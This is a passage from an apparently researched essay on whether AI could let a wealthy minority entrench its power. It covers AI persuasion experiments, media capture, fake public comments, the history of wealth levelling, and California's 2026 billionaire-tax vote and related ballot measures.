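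The usual defence against media capture is competition. Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat showed in 2006 that silencing many independent outlets is expensive, because each must receive what it would have earned by being the only one to publish the story. If an exclusive is worth $10 million, silencing one outlet costs $10 million and silencing ten costs $100 million. Competition works well against a corrupt minister, whom some owners will be glad to expose. It works less well when the issue is a wealth tax that all ten owners would have to pay, because they can share an interest in opposing it without being bribed.

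Media owners also cannot make people watch, but poorer people may have fewer alternatives to a biased source. In *Where do people get their news?*, Kennedy and Prat (2019) used surveys from 36 countries and found that media power was highly concentrated, with television companies in the top positions. They also found that social and economic inequality was associated with inequality in information.

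### Persuading people in conversation

Unlike a newspaper, which gives all its readers the same article, an AI system can answer each reader's objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how much this helps to persuade people. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100.

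On average, talking with an AI moved people's opinions by 9.4 points relative to people who had no such conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed. Conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A month after people talked with one of the models, 36 to 42% of the original effect remained.

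Giving the AI personal information added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average, even though many people fear messages tailored to each voter's personality and background. The number of factual claims mattered far more, but accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Under the most persuasive conditions, the AI made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

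Campaigns have always employed people to persuade voters, so it matters whether AI does it better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

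| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

None of the 275 people in the first two studies reliably beat the AI average. The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume, since it wrote about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

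The advantage extended to behaviour. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

However, these effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders any longer had a detectable effect on donations.

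The effect on an election therefore depends heavily on timing and reach. If 5% of voters had one such conversation ten months before an election, average opinion across the whole electorate would differ by only 0.1 points on election day. If half of all voters had the conversation the day before, the difference would be more than six points. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but neither study tested this.

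Both calculations assume that people outside a paid study would listen as the participants did. The conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would give that much time to a stranger's arguments about tax. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that such conversations are hard to reproduce without payment, and that people who would never join such a study may react differently. But campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange texts with voters, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week for their own reasons. Studies haven't found that telling people AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive.

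Also, neither study had rival AI systems try to persuade the same voter. In a real campaign over a wealth tax, a voter may hear one AI argue against the tax and another argue for it. We don't know whether two equally persuasive AIs would cancel each other out, or whether the voter would stop listening to both.

### Dividing and distracting

A wealthy minority might not care what most people believe, as long as those people are divided or distracted. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to explain why a ruling group might prefer a divided public. In the model, the group needs majority support for whichever of two policies it currently prefers. Its preference changes with events it cannot predict, and it can pay to change people's minds.

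Changing many minds costs disproportionately more than changing a few. In one version of the model, the cost of moving a share x of the public is k·x², where k measures how expensive persuasion is. Moving support from 70% to 50% then costs sixteen times as much as moving it from 55% to 50%. A group that may need the opposite policy next year is better off with a nearly evenly split public, because it can win a majority for either policy cheaply. As AI lowers k, the group moves the public towards an even split more quickly.

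A rival changes this calculation. If two groups with opposite aims take turns in power, the one in office may want a majority too large for its opponent to overturn. Let H be the value of getting one's preferred policy. In the two-period version of the model, the opponent will pay to overturn a majority only if support is within a distance Δ of 50%, where

k·Δ² = H, so Δ = √(H/k)

| Cost of persuasion (k divided by H) | Majority that is safe from the opponent |
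|---|---|
| 100 | 60% |
| 25 | 70% |
| 6.25 | 90% |
| 4 | 100% |
| less than 4 | none |

When persuasion is expensive, rivalry can produce public agreement, because each side tries to build a large majority that the other can't easily reverse. Once persuasion becomes very cheap, no majority is secure, and the public in Kunievsky's simulations becomes evenly divided again.

The model doesn't fit the wealthy minority very well. Its ruling group wants to divide people because it may change its own mind, but wealthy people can be fairly sure they will oppose a wealth tax next year too. If the group in the model always wanted the same policy, it would persuade a bare majority once and then stop. The model also has only one issue, so it can't address the more familiar worry that the wealthy could keep people who agree about taxes apart by making them quarrel about immigration or religion. Kunievsky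 assumes that persuasion works and asks what a ruling group would do with it, so his results are not evidence that anyone is using persuasion this way.

Most of the evidence on distraction is about governments. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2017) studied more than 43,000 social media posts written by people who worked for a Chinese local government and posed as ordinary citizens. Nearly all the posts avoided argument and praised the country, its history or its officials, although many observers had expected them to attack the government's critics. The posts came in bursts, often when protest seemed likely. King, Pan and Roberts estimated that the Chinese government produced about 448 million such posts a year. With AI, far fewer people could do the same work.

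This shows what a government thought was worth paying for, but not whether it worked. Stronger evidence of an effect comes from Italy, where the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built a private television network in the 1980s that at first showed only entertainment. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei found in 2019 that people in areas that received the network earlier were more likely to vote for his party when he entered politics in 1994, and the effect lasted for five elections. People who had watched as children were also less involved in civic life as adults. A wealthy owner may gain politically even from programmes with no political content. Similarly, in the experiment on X, the algorithm showed people 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 21% more from entertainment accounts.

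Distraction is most useful before a reform comes up for a decision. Once a tax is on the ballot, even voters who follow little news have to decide on it. Because the date of the vote is fixed, organisers can also save their money and volunteers for the final weeks, when people are most likely to remember a reminder. A minority that relied on distraction would therefore have to keep the question off the ballot.

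### Hiding how many people disagree

People who want change may do nothing because they think few others want it, as in threshold models of revolt. The same misjudgement can affect lawful politics, because people are reluctant to donate to a campaign they think is hopeless.

People can be very wrong about what others think, even without censorship. In a 2022 study, Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber asked Americans what percentage of their fellow citizens supported several major climate policies. The average guess was 37 to 43%, while actual support was 66 to 80%.

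Something similar might affect taxes. According to *A Distorting Mirror*, a working paper on press coverage, Americans have told pollsters for four decades that they favour higher taxes on business and the wealthy, while tax policy has moved sharply the other way. The paper examines whether two national newspapers' coverage of those preferences helps explain the gap. If the polls are right, most people were never persuaded that the wealthy should pay less, so persuasion can't be the main obstacle. That makes hidden agreement, lobbying and the competing demands of other issues more plausible explanations.

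Censors can deliberately hide disagreement. In a 2013 paper, King, Pan and Roberts found that Chinese censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people together, even when those posts supported the government. People could complain, but had trouble finding out who would act with them.

Fake supporters have much the same effect. In 2017 the American telecommunications regulator asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal, but a single college student submitted 7.7 million opposing it. Even then, this method didn't require wealth, and AI now makes it easier to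 have each fake comment sound like a different person.

It is less clear that revealing the true numbers makes people act. In 2016, Davide Cantoni, David Yang and colleagues told some students in Hong Kong how many of their fellow students planned to attend a protest march the next day. Those who learned that more people planned to go than they had expected became less likely to go. Perhaps they felt they were no longer needed. This was a regular march in an established movement, so people might behave differently at the start of a dangerous uprising. But the study does show that hiding support for a cause can sometimes increase turnout.

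A secret ballot also makes hiding discontent much less useful to the wealthy minority, because a voter can support a wealth tax without knowing whether anyone else will. Hiding discontent can still keep candidates from proposing the tax and donors from backing it, but if the question reaches voters, the count shows how many agree. Fake comments are therefore a greater danger to consultations, where officials can't reliably count people, than to elections.

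### Lies, one-sided truth and advertising

These routes can work without lies. Suppose a wealth tax applies only to fortunes above $1 billion. A campaign against it would be lying if it claimed that the state will seize ordinary people's homes. If it reported that three founders have left the state but omitted the two hundred who stayed, it would give a false impression, even though every statement might be true. If it bought an advertisement under its own name arguing that the tax will reduce investment, it would be campaigning openly and within the rules, and it might be right.

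In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one model to use made-up information. The model made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that inaccurate claims increased persuasion. The extra errors of the most persuasive systems therefore look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason they persuaded people.

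But inaccuracy didn't hurt the persuaders much either. In the 2026 study, participants who heard more inaccurate claims were barely more likely to feel their partner had lied. A rule against false statements would protect people from some errors but leave AI with most of its power to persuade.

Leaving out information can also influence political attitudes. In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead. The viewers learned about events that Fox had covered less, and some of their political attitudes changed. Fact-checkers would have had trouble filling this gap because they check what an outlet has said, so people need to use another source to learn what it left out.

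Open advertising is the easiest to answer, since opponents can see who paid and what the advertisement claims. Its effects also tend to be modest. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 randomised experiments on American political advertisements and found small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. These results are a reason not to assume that advertising has a large effect in California's campaign over a billionaire tax. A voter who hears a fair argument against a tax and votes no has not been manipulated, even if a billionaire paid for the argument.

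### What AI can do for the majority

The facts about wealth taxes can sometimes help the majority. Ilyana Kuziemko and three colleagues reported in 2015 that telling Americans about inequality made them more worried about it but barely changed the taxes they wanted. The estate tax, the US tax on large inheritances, was an exception. Support for it roughly doubled when people learned how few families pay it. Manipulated information is therefore most useful to the wealthy when people misunderstand who would pay a tax, but one accurate answer can also do the most to counter it in those cases.

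A chatbot could give that answer to anyone who asked. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that talking to AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a conversation with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, and the effect was still there two months later. Costello and colleagues have since found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so its effect depends on who decides what it argues for.

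Digital tools can also make organising easier. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied the Russian social network VK during the protests of 2011. They estimated in 2020 that a 10% increase in the number of VK users in a city raised the number of protesters by 19%. VK also increased support for the government, so it seems to have helped protest by helping people coordinate, without turning more of them against the authorities. AI that translates leaflets, answers volunteers' questions and arranges transport might help a movement in the same way, even if it changed nobody's opinion.

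Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could let small charities and local activists compete with much richer opponents. They add that the benefit depends on which sources of information AI replaces. An AI system that gets one claim in five wrong could still leave people better informed if they would otherwise have read only misleading leaflets, but worse informed if they would have read a careful newspaper.

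### Access to the models and control of the assistants

The evidence suggests that whoever can pay for the largest model would have only a limited lasting advantage in persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, and a hundredfold increase with about 3.2. Additional training mattered more. It raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched one of OpenAI's leading models of the previous year.

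A poorer campaign may therefore be able to afford an AI persuader nearly as good as its opponent's. In the spending contest described earlier, spending more on a better model soon brings little further advantage. However, developers could still keep their best training methods to themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of the same OpenAI model and found a difference of 3.5 points, apparently because of training alone.

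Money spent on reach may have no such ceiling. Suppose one side's system moves each listener by 12 points and reaches 30% of voters, which moves average opinion by 3.6 points. A rival system that moves each listener by 10 points but reaches only 3% of voters moves average opinion by 0.3 points. The first side's effect is twelve times as large, almost entirely because it reaches ten times as many voters. Equal access to AI models would not remove that advantage while a few people own the platforms where voters spend their time.

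Campaigns must pay to reach people, while AI assistants already reach their users. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if both sides had equal access to AI models, the companies supplying them could influence a contest by deciding which positions a model will argue for. A supplier could do this without winning long debates. If an assistant used by 40% of voters moved its users' opinions by one point on average, opinion across the electorate would move by 0.4 points. That is comparable to the lower estimate of Fox News's effect in 2000, although a point of opinion is not the same as a percentage point of votes.

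An assistant can influence people even when its purpose isn't to persuade them. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who wrote about social media with a writing assistant that favoured one side tended to move towards that side, both in their text and in a survey afterwards. Someone who asks an assistant to explain a proposed wealth tax might similarly take away the points it happened to list first.

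A few people can quickly change what a chatbot tells a large number of users. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. The answers were so strange that users noticed within hours. But if an assistant mentioned capital flight whenever someone asked about a wealth tax, and seldom mentioned revenue, each answer could be accurate and no single user would see the pattern. Outsiders could find it by asking the same question thousands of times and comparing the answers with those of other assistants.

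Governments can also exploit private companies' control. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, warn that even owners who behave responsibly become vulnerable to pressure from autocratic governments when they control so much. Several competing assistants with different owners would make this pressure harder to apply. But they would protect a debate about taxing wealth less well if all the private owners opposed the tax, unless public bodies, charities or cooperatives owned some of the assistants.

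## Whether concentrated wealth has been overruled before

Large concentrations of wealth have shrunk before, and historians disagree about why. Some proposed causes depended on mass armies or on workers whom owners needed, and AI might make both unnecessary. Others depended only on votes and a state that enforced the result.

### Scheidel's four causes

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel surveys inequality since the Stone Age and concludes that only four things have ever reduced it on a large scale: wars that mobilise whole populations, revolutions, the collapse of states, and plagues. He argues that elections, schooling and peaceful reform have done little by themselves.

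Japan is one of Walter Scheidel's main examples of war reducing inequality. The top 1% there received about a fifth of reported income in 1938 and about 6% in 1945. During the war, the government capped rents and dividends, taxes and inflation reduced fortunes, and bombs destroyed much of the country's physical capital. The American occupiers then broke up the family conglomerates and made landlords sell land to their tenants.

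Plague narrowed the gap between owners and workers by raising wages. Suppose repeated outbreaks halve the number of workers but leave all the land and tools intact, and that land and tools together earn half of all income. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, each survivor's wage rises by 41% and the owners' total income falls by 29%. English labourers' real wages rose even more, roughly doubling in the century after the Black Death. But in much of eastern Europe landlords bound peasants more tightly to the land, so scarcity helped workers only where nobody could force them to work. Scarcity would not help workers at all if owners could replace the missing ones with machines.

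In Russia and China, revolutionary governments seized land and firms. They needed mass followings and, in Russia, soldiers who would not defend the old order. State collapse can break up fortunes without either. When the western Roman Empire fell, great families lost estates in distant provinces because nobody could enforce their claims. A collapse might reduce inequality even more in an automated economy, because a share in a robot factory is worth nothing without a court to uphold it, unless the owner has their own armed machines. It would also leave most other people poorer.

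Scheidel's claim that only violence has substantially reduced inequality is hard to test. He attributes some peaceful land reforms to violence because the governments that passed them feared revolution. Nearly every government faces some threat of violence, so few reforms could count as evidence against the claim.

### Taxes as a debt to soldiers

Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied taxes in twenty countries over two centuries for *Taxing the Rich* (2016). They found that mass war reliably led to heavy taxes on the rich, while the spread of the vote and rising inequality did not. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918 and reached 94% during the Second World War.

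Scheve and Stasavage explain heavy taxes on the rich by an idea of fairness. When a state conscripts young men while factory owners profit from war contracts, people come to think that the owners owe something too. Advocates of these taxes called for the "conscription of wealth". The argument loses its force without a mass army, and Scheve and Stasavage think mass armies went out of use well before modern AI. Railways had made it possible to move and supply millions of soldiers, and precision weapons later made such numbers unnecessary. A war fought by drones would require even less sacrifice from the majority, so anyone who wanted to tax the wealthy minority heavily would need a different argument.

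### Homes and pensions

In *Richer and More Equal* (2024), the economist Daniel Waldenström argues that wealth became more equal in Western countries during the twentieth century mainly because ordinary people acquired wealth, rather than because of violence or taxes. Better schooling and higher wages let them buy homes and save for retirement, and homes and retirement savings now make up most household wealth. Sweden stayed neutral in both world wars, yet it became more equal much as the countries that fought did.

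On this account, the wealthy minority did not have to become poorer for its share of wealth to fall. Suppose it starts with 60% of all wealth, and its wealth grows by 1% a year for seventy years while everyone else's grows by 3.5%. The minority's wealth doubles, but its share falls to 21%.

The violent and peaceful accounts partly describe different decades. Top wealth shares in France and Britain fell steeply between 1914 and 1945, when bombing, inflation and taxes destroyed large fortunes, and home ownership better explains why they kept falling after the wars. Waldenström's account of the past is more hopeful because it doesn't require a catastrophe, but full automation would more directly undermine the process he describes, because the majority built its wealth from wages.

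| What reduced the imbalance | What it relied on | Under full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Mass war | millions of soldiers and munitions workers | machines fight, so the majority has less claim to compensation |
| Plague | scarce workers | owners replace the dead with machines |
| Revolution | crowds, and soldiers who change sides | fails if the government's machines obey it |
| State collapse | neither armies nor wages | could still wipe out owners' legal claims |
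| Homes and pensions | wages that people could save | needs some other income to save from |
| Peacetime laws | votes and officials who enforce them | can work for as long as votes count |

### What American reformers did in peacetime

The United States offers the best evidence for the last row. In 1894 Congress passed a 2% tax on incomes above $4,000, and the Supreme Court struck it down a year later by five votes to four. Reformers then had to amend the Constitution, which took two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. They succeeded in 1913, before the country entered either world war. That year another amendment let voters elect senators, whom state legislatures had previously chosen.

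Congress also raised taxes on the rich in peacetime, during the Depression. The top income tax rate went from 25% to 63% in 1932, and a 1935 law raised it to 79%. These increases are evidence against the view that only mass war produces such rates, although the 79% rate applied only to incomes above $5 million, which hardly anyone had.

The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz argued from this history in 2026 that politics can reverse the present concentration too. In his account, new technology gives some firms lasting power over their markets, and government decides how far that power grows. Reformers restrained this power from the Progressive Era, around the start of the twentieth century, to the New Deal of the 1930s, and later governments let it return.

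The timing only partly supports him. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated in 2016 that the wealthiest 0.1% of Americans owned about a quarter of all wealth in 1929, after two decades of Progressive reform. Their share fell to 7% by 1978, but a stock market crash, a depression and a world war came in between, so it is unclear how much of the fall the reforms caused. The share had climbed back to 22% by 2012. A review from Cal State Fullerton reports that all the major data sources show such a rise, though they disagree about its size. The review also says that concentration sped up as Congress cut top tax rates in the 1980s, but it doesn't establish that the cuts were responsible.

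AI would affect some of these reforms more than others. The New Deal's protection for unions, its minimum wage and its payroll-funded pensions depend on people having jobs, and strikes helped to win these reforms. Competition law, inheritance taxes and the income tax amendment depend on a majority that can outvote the wealthy minority, even if nobody in that majority earns a wage.

### Whose wishes become policy

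In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested whether American majorities get their way. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each question, they estimated what people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution wanted, and where the main interest groups stood.

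Gilens and Page found that the wishes of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well when considered alone. When the analysis also accounted for affluent people and interest groups, the influence of middle-income people dropped almost to zero. The government adopted about 18% of policy changes when one in five affluent people favoured them, and about 45% when four in five did.

Critics answered that middle-income and affluent people want nearly the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes influence policy. Omar Bashir showed in 2015 that the method could find no influence for middle-income people even if they had a lot of it. In 2017 Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined the same questions and found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time, or roughly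 98 times to 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Gilens responds that a middle class that gets what it wants only because richer people want it too has no power of its own. This matters more for the future than for the past. People at the 90th income percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, and most of them were employees. A surgeon and a nurse would both lose if employers stopped needing people, so they would often be on the same side of questions about AI, against a wealthy minority far too small to show up in these surveys. The study therefore can't settle how much power that minority has.

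Its figures do show that the status quo has a strong advantage. Even when four Americans in five wanted a change, they got it less than half the time.

### A 5% tax on California's billionaires

A more direct test came in November 2026, when Californians voted on Proposition 40. A healthcare workers' union had proposed this tax increase to replace federal money that Congress had cut from health programmes. California lets citizens put laws and constitutional amendments to a public vote, where a simple majority decides, but its legislature needs two-thirds of its members to raise taxes. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) explains that most tax increases in recent decades have therefore gone through the ballot.

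The one-time tax would have taken 5% of a billionaire's net worth. According to the Hoover Institution's *PROP 40*, a critical guide for voters, the rate applied to the whole fortune, not just the part above $1 billion, phasing in gradually up to $1.1 billion. The tax excluded directly owned property and most pensions. It covered billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote, so that nobody could avoid it by leaving later.

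Proposition 40's single 5% levy on wealth might have applied to about 250 people. Boll and colleagues put their combined wealth at $2.3 trillion in July 2026 and report that it had grown by 144% in the three years to the end of 2025, which they attribute to the AI boom. Since 1982 the wealth of the state's richest families, about 45 of them today, had grown by 8.5% a year after inflation, compared with 1.4% for the average family's income. At those rates, the levy would have offset about nine months of the divergence between the two. It would have raised a great deal of money, but it would not have stopped the imbalance from growing or come close to reversing it.

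California voters rejected Prop. 40, a tax on billionaires, by 52.8% to 47.2% (CalMatters, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*). It would have passed if about three in every hundred voters had switched from no to yes.

### What the opponents spent

CalMatters found that wealthy opponents of California's billionaire tax gave $378.4 million, while the campaign for it raised $33.5 million. The Los Angeles Times puts total spending on Proposition 40 and two linked measures at over $400 million, more than 90% of it against the tax (*Billionaire tax rejected on concern squeezing California's ultra-rich would harm the economy*).

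The largest donor was Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, who gave $102 million. KTVU, in *Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box*, estimates his fortune at $231 billion. If he had owed the tax, his bill would have been about $11.6 billion, so the gift made financial sense if it reduced his chance of paying by one percentage point. Mancur Olson's theory of small groups predicts this kind of donor.

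Still, the opponents spent less than 1% of what the tax might have raised. In the contest model used earlier, with m = 1, each side would have spent a quarter of the prize. Each donor may have left it to the others to pay, or more advertising may soon have stopped changing votes. The second explanation would be evidence against the strong version of the effort step.

The opponents also put two rival measures on the ballot. Either would have cancelled the tax if it had passed with more votes than Proposition 40. The Hindustan Times, in *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes*, reports that the countermeasures also forced the union to spend most of its available money on collecting signatures, leaving it little to answer the opponents' advertisements, text messages and mailers.

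Many of those messages told people that the tax could one day reach their own savings. Hwang (2026), in *California billionaire tax headed for defeat*, calls that claim "largely misleading". It had some basis because, as the Hoover Institution points out, two-thirds of the legislature could have changed any part of the law, including the $1 billion threshold. But lawmakers who wanted to tax ordinary savings would have needed a two-thirds vote, and would then have faced the savers at the next election.

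### Departures and disputed revenue

Six billionaires, including Brin and his co-founder Larry Page, announced that they were leaving California between the filing of the proposal and 1 January. The Hoover Institution calculates that they took about $536 billion, close to 30%, out of the tax base, or about $27 billion in tax at the 5% rate. Supporters replied that all six would still have owed the money because nobody can legally change residence in the 77 days available, a dispute the courts would have had to settle.

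This disagreement accounts for much of the gap between the revenue estimates. The blog libertylensecon, in *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, sets out how the supporters' figure shrinks under the opponents' assumptions:

| Step | Revenue from the tax |
|---|---|
| 5% of $2.19 trillion | $109.5 billion |
| Leave out people who had already moved away, and homes | $94.2 billion |
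| Leave out the six announced departures | $67.5 billion |
| Allow for the further departures seen under European wealth taxes | about $40 billion |

Boll and colleagues still expected the tax to raise about $100 billion after removing Larry Ellison of Oracle, who was one of the people wrongly included. Their estimate isn't neutral either, since Saez advised on the design of the tax. CBS News cites a Stanford study with an estimate of only about $30 billion. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office gave no figure more precise than "tens of billions of dollars" in *Proposition 40* (2026).

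The sides disagreed even more about what would happen afterwards, because a billionaire who leaves also stops paying California income tax. Economists can value the lost payments as they would a share's future dividends. If the discount rate is three percentage points above the payments' growth rate, losing $2 billion a year costs the state $67 billion, so a wealth tax that raised $40 billion would leave it much worse off. Losing $1 billion a year costs $33 billion, and the state comes out ahead. The central estimate from libertylensecon was a net loss of $24.7 billion. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the state to lose less than $1 billion a year, and Fortune reported that even if every billionaire left, the lost income tax would take about 25 years to add up to $100 billion.

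A voter could therefore oppose the tax without having been fooled. The departures also show that a state's tax is much easier to escape than a nation's. Moving from California to Florida doesn't require a visa, and American citizens generally still owe federal tax if they move abroad.

### Explanations other than money

Proposition 40 had powerful opponents who were not billionaires. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, fought it from early on, and the state's teachers' union, its medical association and Planned Parenthood joined him. *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (WFTV) reports that the union behind the measure offered in June to cut the rate to 2%, but Newsom's office still called the tax fundamentally flawed. The economist John Matsusaka told CalMatters before the vote that money does not buy people's core values but can exploit uncertainty, and that voters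 listen to counterarguments when their own side is divided. The effects of money and the Democratic split are therefore hard to separate, because advertising works better when a governor and a teachers' union make the same case.

An earlier vote suggests that the governor mattered. In 2022 Californians voted on an extra 1.75% tax on incomes above $2 million. The ride-hailing company Lyft spent millions supporting it and the state Democratic Party backed it, but Governor Newsom opposed it. It lost, with 59.1% voting against it (Hirneisen, *California voters reject tax hike on millionaires to fund EV incentives*). The billionaire tax did better, even though its opponents spent far more.

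Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, offers a simpler explanation, that Californians have long voted against higher taxes. But on the same day they voted to extend a higher income tax on people earning over $371,000. Voters in Washington upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and voters in Colorado also chose higher rates for high earners. The measure Californians rejected was a tax on wealth, which no American state had tried.

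The result also did not go against the wishes of a clear majority. A poll just before the election found that 45% of voters wanted to tax billionaires more to pay for public services, while 35% thought it more important to keep billionaires in the state. Only 46% favoured Proposition 40, and support had been falling. The fall coincided with heavy advertising, so the campaign may have caused it, but how support would have changed with equal budgets is unknown.

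Proposition 41, one of the two rival measures, would have stopped new state taxes from bypassing a limit on state spending. The same billionaires had put it on the ballot, but Paviour reports in *Proposition 42 passes, creating new obstacle to future California wealth taxes* that they stopped funding it in September. Nearly 55% of voters rejected it. Because its donors had already given up on it, its defeat is weak evidence that money could not decide the outcome.

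### The ban that did pass

They kept paying for Proposition 42, and it passed. It amends the state constitution to forbid new taxes on personal property such as shares, business interests and retirement accounts, but not on real estate. It also forbids retroactive taxes except in declared emergencies, so a future tax could not use an earlier residency date as Proposition 40 did. The Los Angeles Times, in *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026), reports just over 51% in favour with about 96% of votes counted. These are news organisations' counts from before the official certification, which the California Secretary of State (2026) said was due by 11 December.

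Billionaires provided $159 million for the measure, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). Advertisements for the measure featured firefighters, police officers and building workers, and presented it as a way to protect pensions.

Proposition 42 comes closer to entrenchment than the defeat of the tax does, because a small group used its wealth to change the rules for later attempts. The legislature can no longer pass a wealth tax by itself. But the barrier is weak. Proposition 40 was already a constitutional amendment, and a lawyer quoted in the Hindustan Times explains that voters could allow a wealth tax and impose it in one further amendment. That would take a simple majority in one election. The reformers of 1895 needed two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and they got both in eighteen years.

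The union has said it will try again in 2028 if the legislature doesn't replace the lost health funding. It may face worse conditions, since a political scientist quoted by WFTV doubted that California would soon have another electorate so favourable to Democrats. If the opponents had to spend far more to win again, or the supporters came much closer with the same budget, that would be better evidence than one election of whether reversal is taking more effort.

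### AI money in the midterms

The AI industry also spent directly on the congressional elections held the same day, mostly through political committees that may raise unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of these committees opposed each other, and *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit) gives their totals.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
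|---|---|---|
| Aim | light federal regulation | stricter regulation |
| Backers include | the investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Spending | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its record is weaker evidence of its influence than it looks. If 36 of the 48 had a 95% chance of winning without its money and the other 12 had a 50% chance, about 40 would have won without it on average.

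Results in the contested races were mixed. In a Democratic primary in June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law. He lost, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In South Carolina, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost a seat that her party normally holds easily, despite $4.8 million from a committee closely linked to Leading the Future (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). By then, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the industry's committees changing tactics in response to a backlash in both parties.

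Larger donors did no better. The Straits Times, in *US midterms*, reports that Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, including $205 million in a failed attempt to win a Texas Senate race, and that the crypto industry spent $166 million with similarly disappointing results. These donors may simply have backed the wrong side in a bad year, since the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and voters were angry about prices and a war with Iran.

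The wealthy opponents of California's tax had an easier task because they were defending existing law against an untried proposal, with a popular party's governor on their side, whereas Musk and the crypto industry were trying to hold back a national swing. The AI committees also differed from the anti-tax campaign in that wealthy people funded both sides of the argument over how to regulate AI. Wealthy people were much closer to unanimous in opposing a tax on their own fortunes, although Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News that he didn't mind paying.

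## What measures could keep the imbalance reversible

Donors defeated California's billionaire tax, which they would have paid only once. Trammell and Patel think that containing inequality under full automation would require a permanent tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes, collected almost everywhere. Other proposals would give most people capital of their own or limit the power that wealth can buy.

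### Taxing capital when capital drives growth

Today a yearly tax on capital would slow growth only for a while. Long-run growth comes mostly from inventions that make workers more productive, so an economy that saves less ends up with fewer machines but then grows as fast as before. In the standard growth model, if capital earns 30% of income, cutting investment by a ninth eventually leaves output about 5% lower than it would otherwise be.

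If machines can build more machines without workers, the saving rate determines how fast the economy grows. Suppose capital returns 10% a year and its owners reinvest nine-tenths of that, so the economy grows by 9% a year. Now suppose the state takes 2% of all capital each year and pays it to people who spend half and invest the rest. If the owners consume as much as before, growth drops to 8%. After 50 years the economy is 37% smaller than it would have been, though still 47 times its original size.

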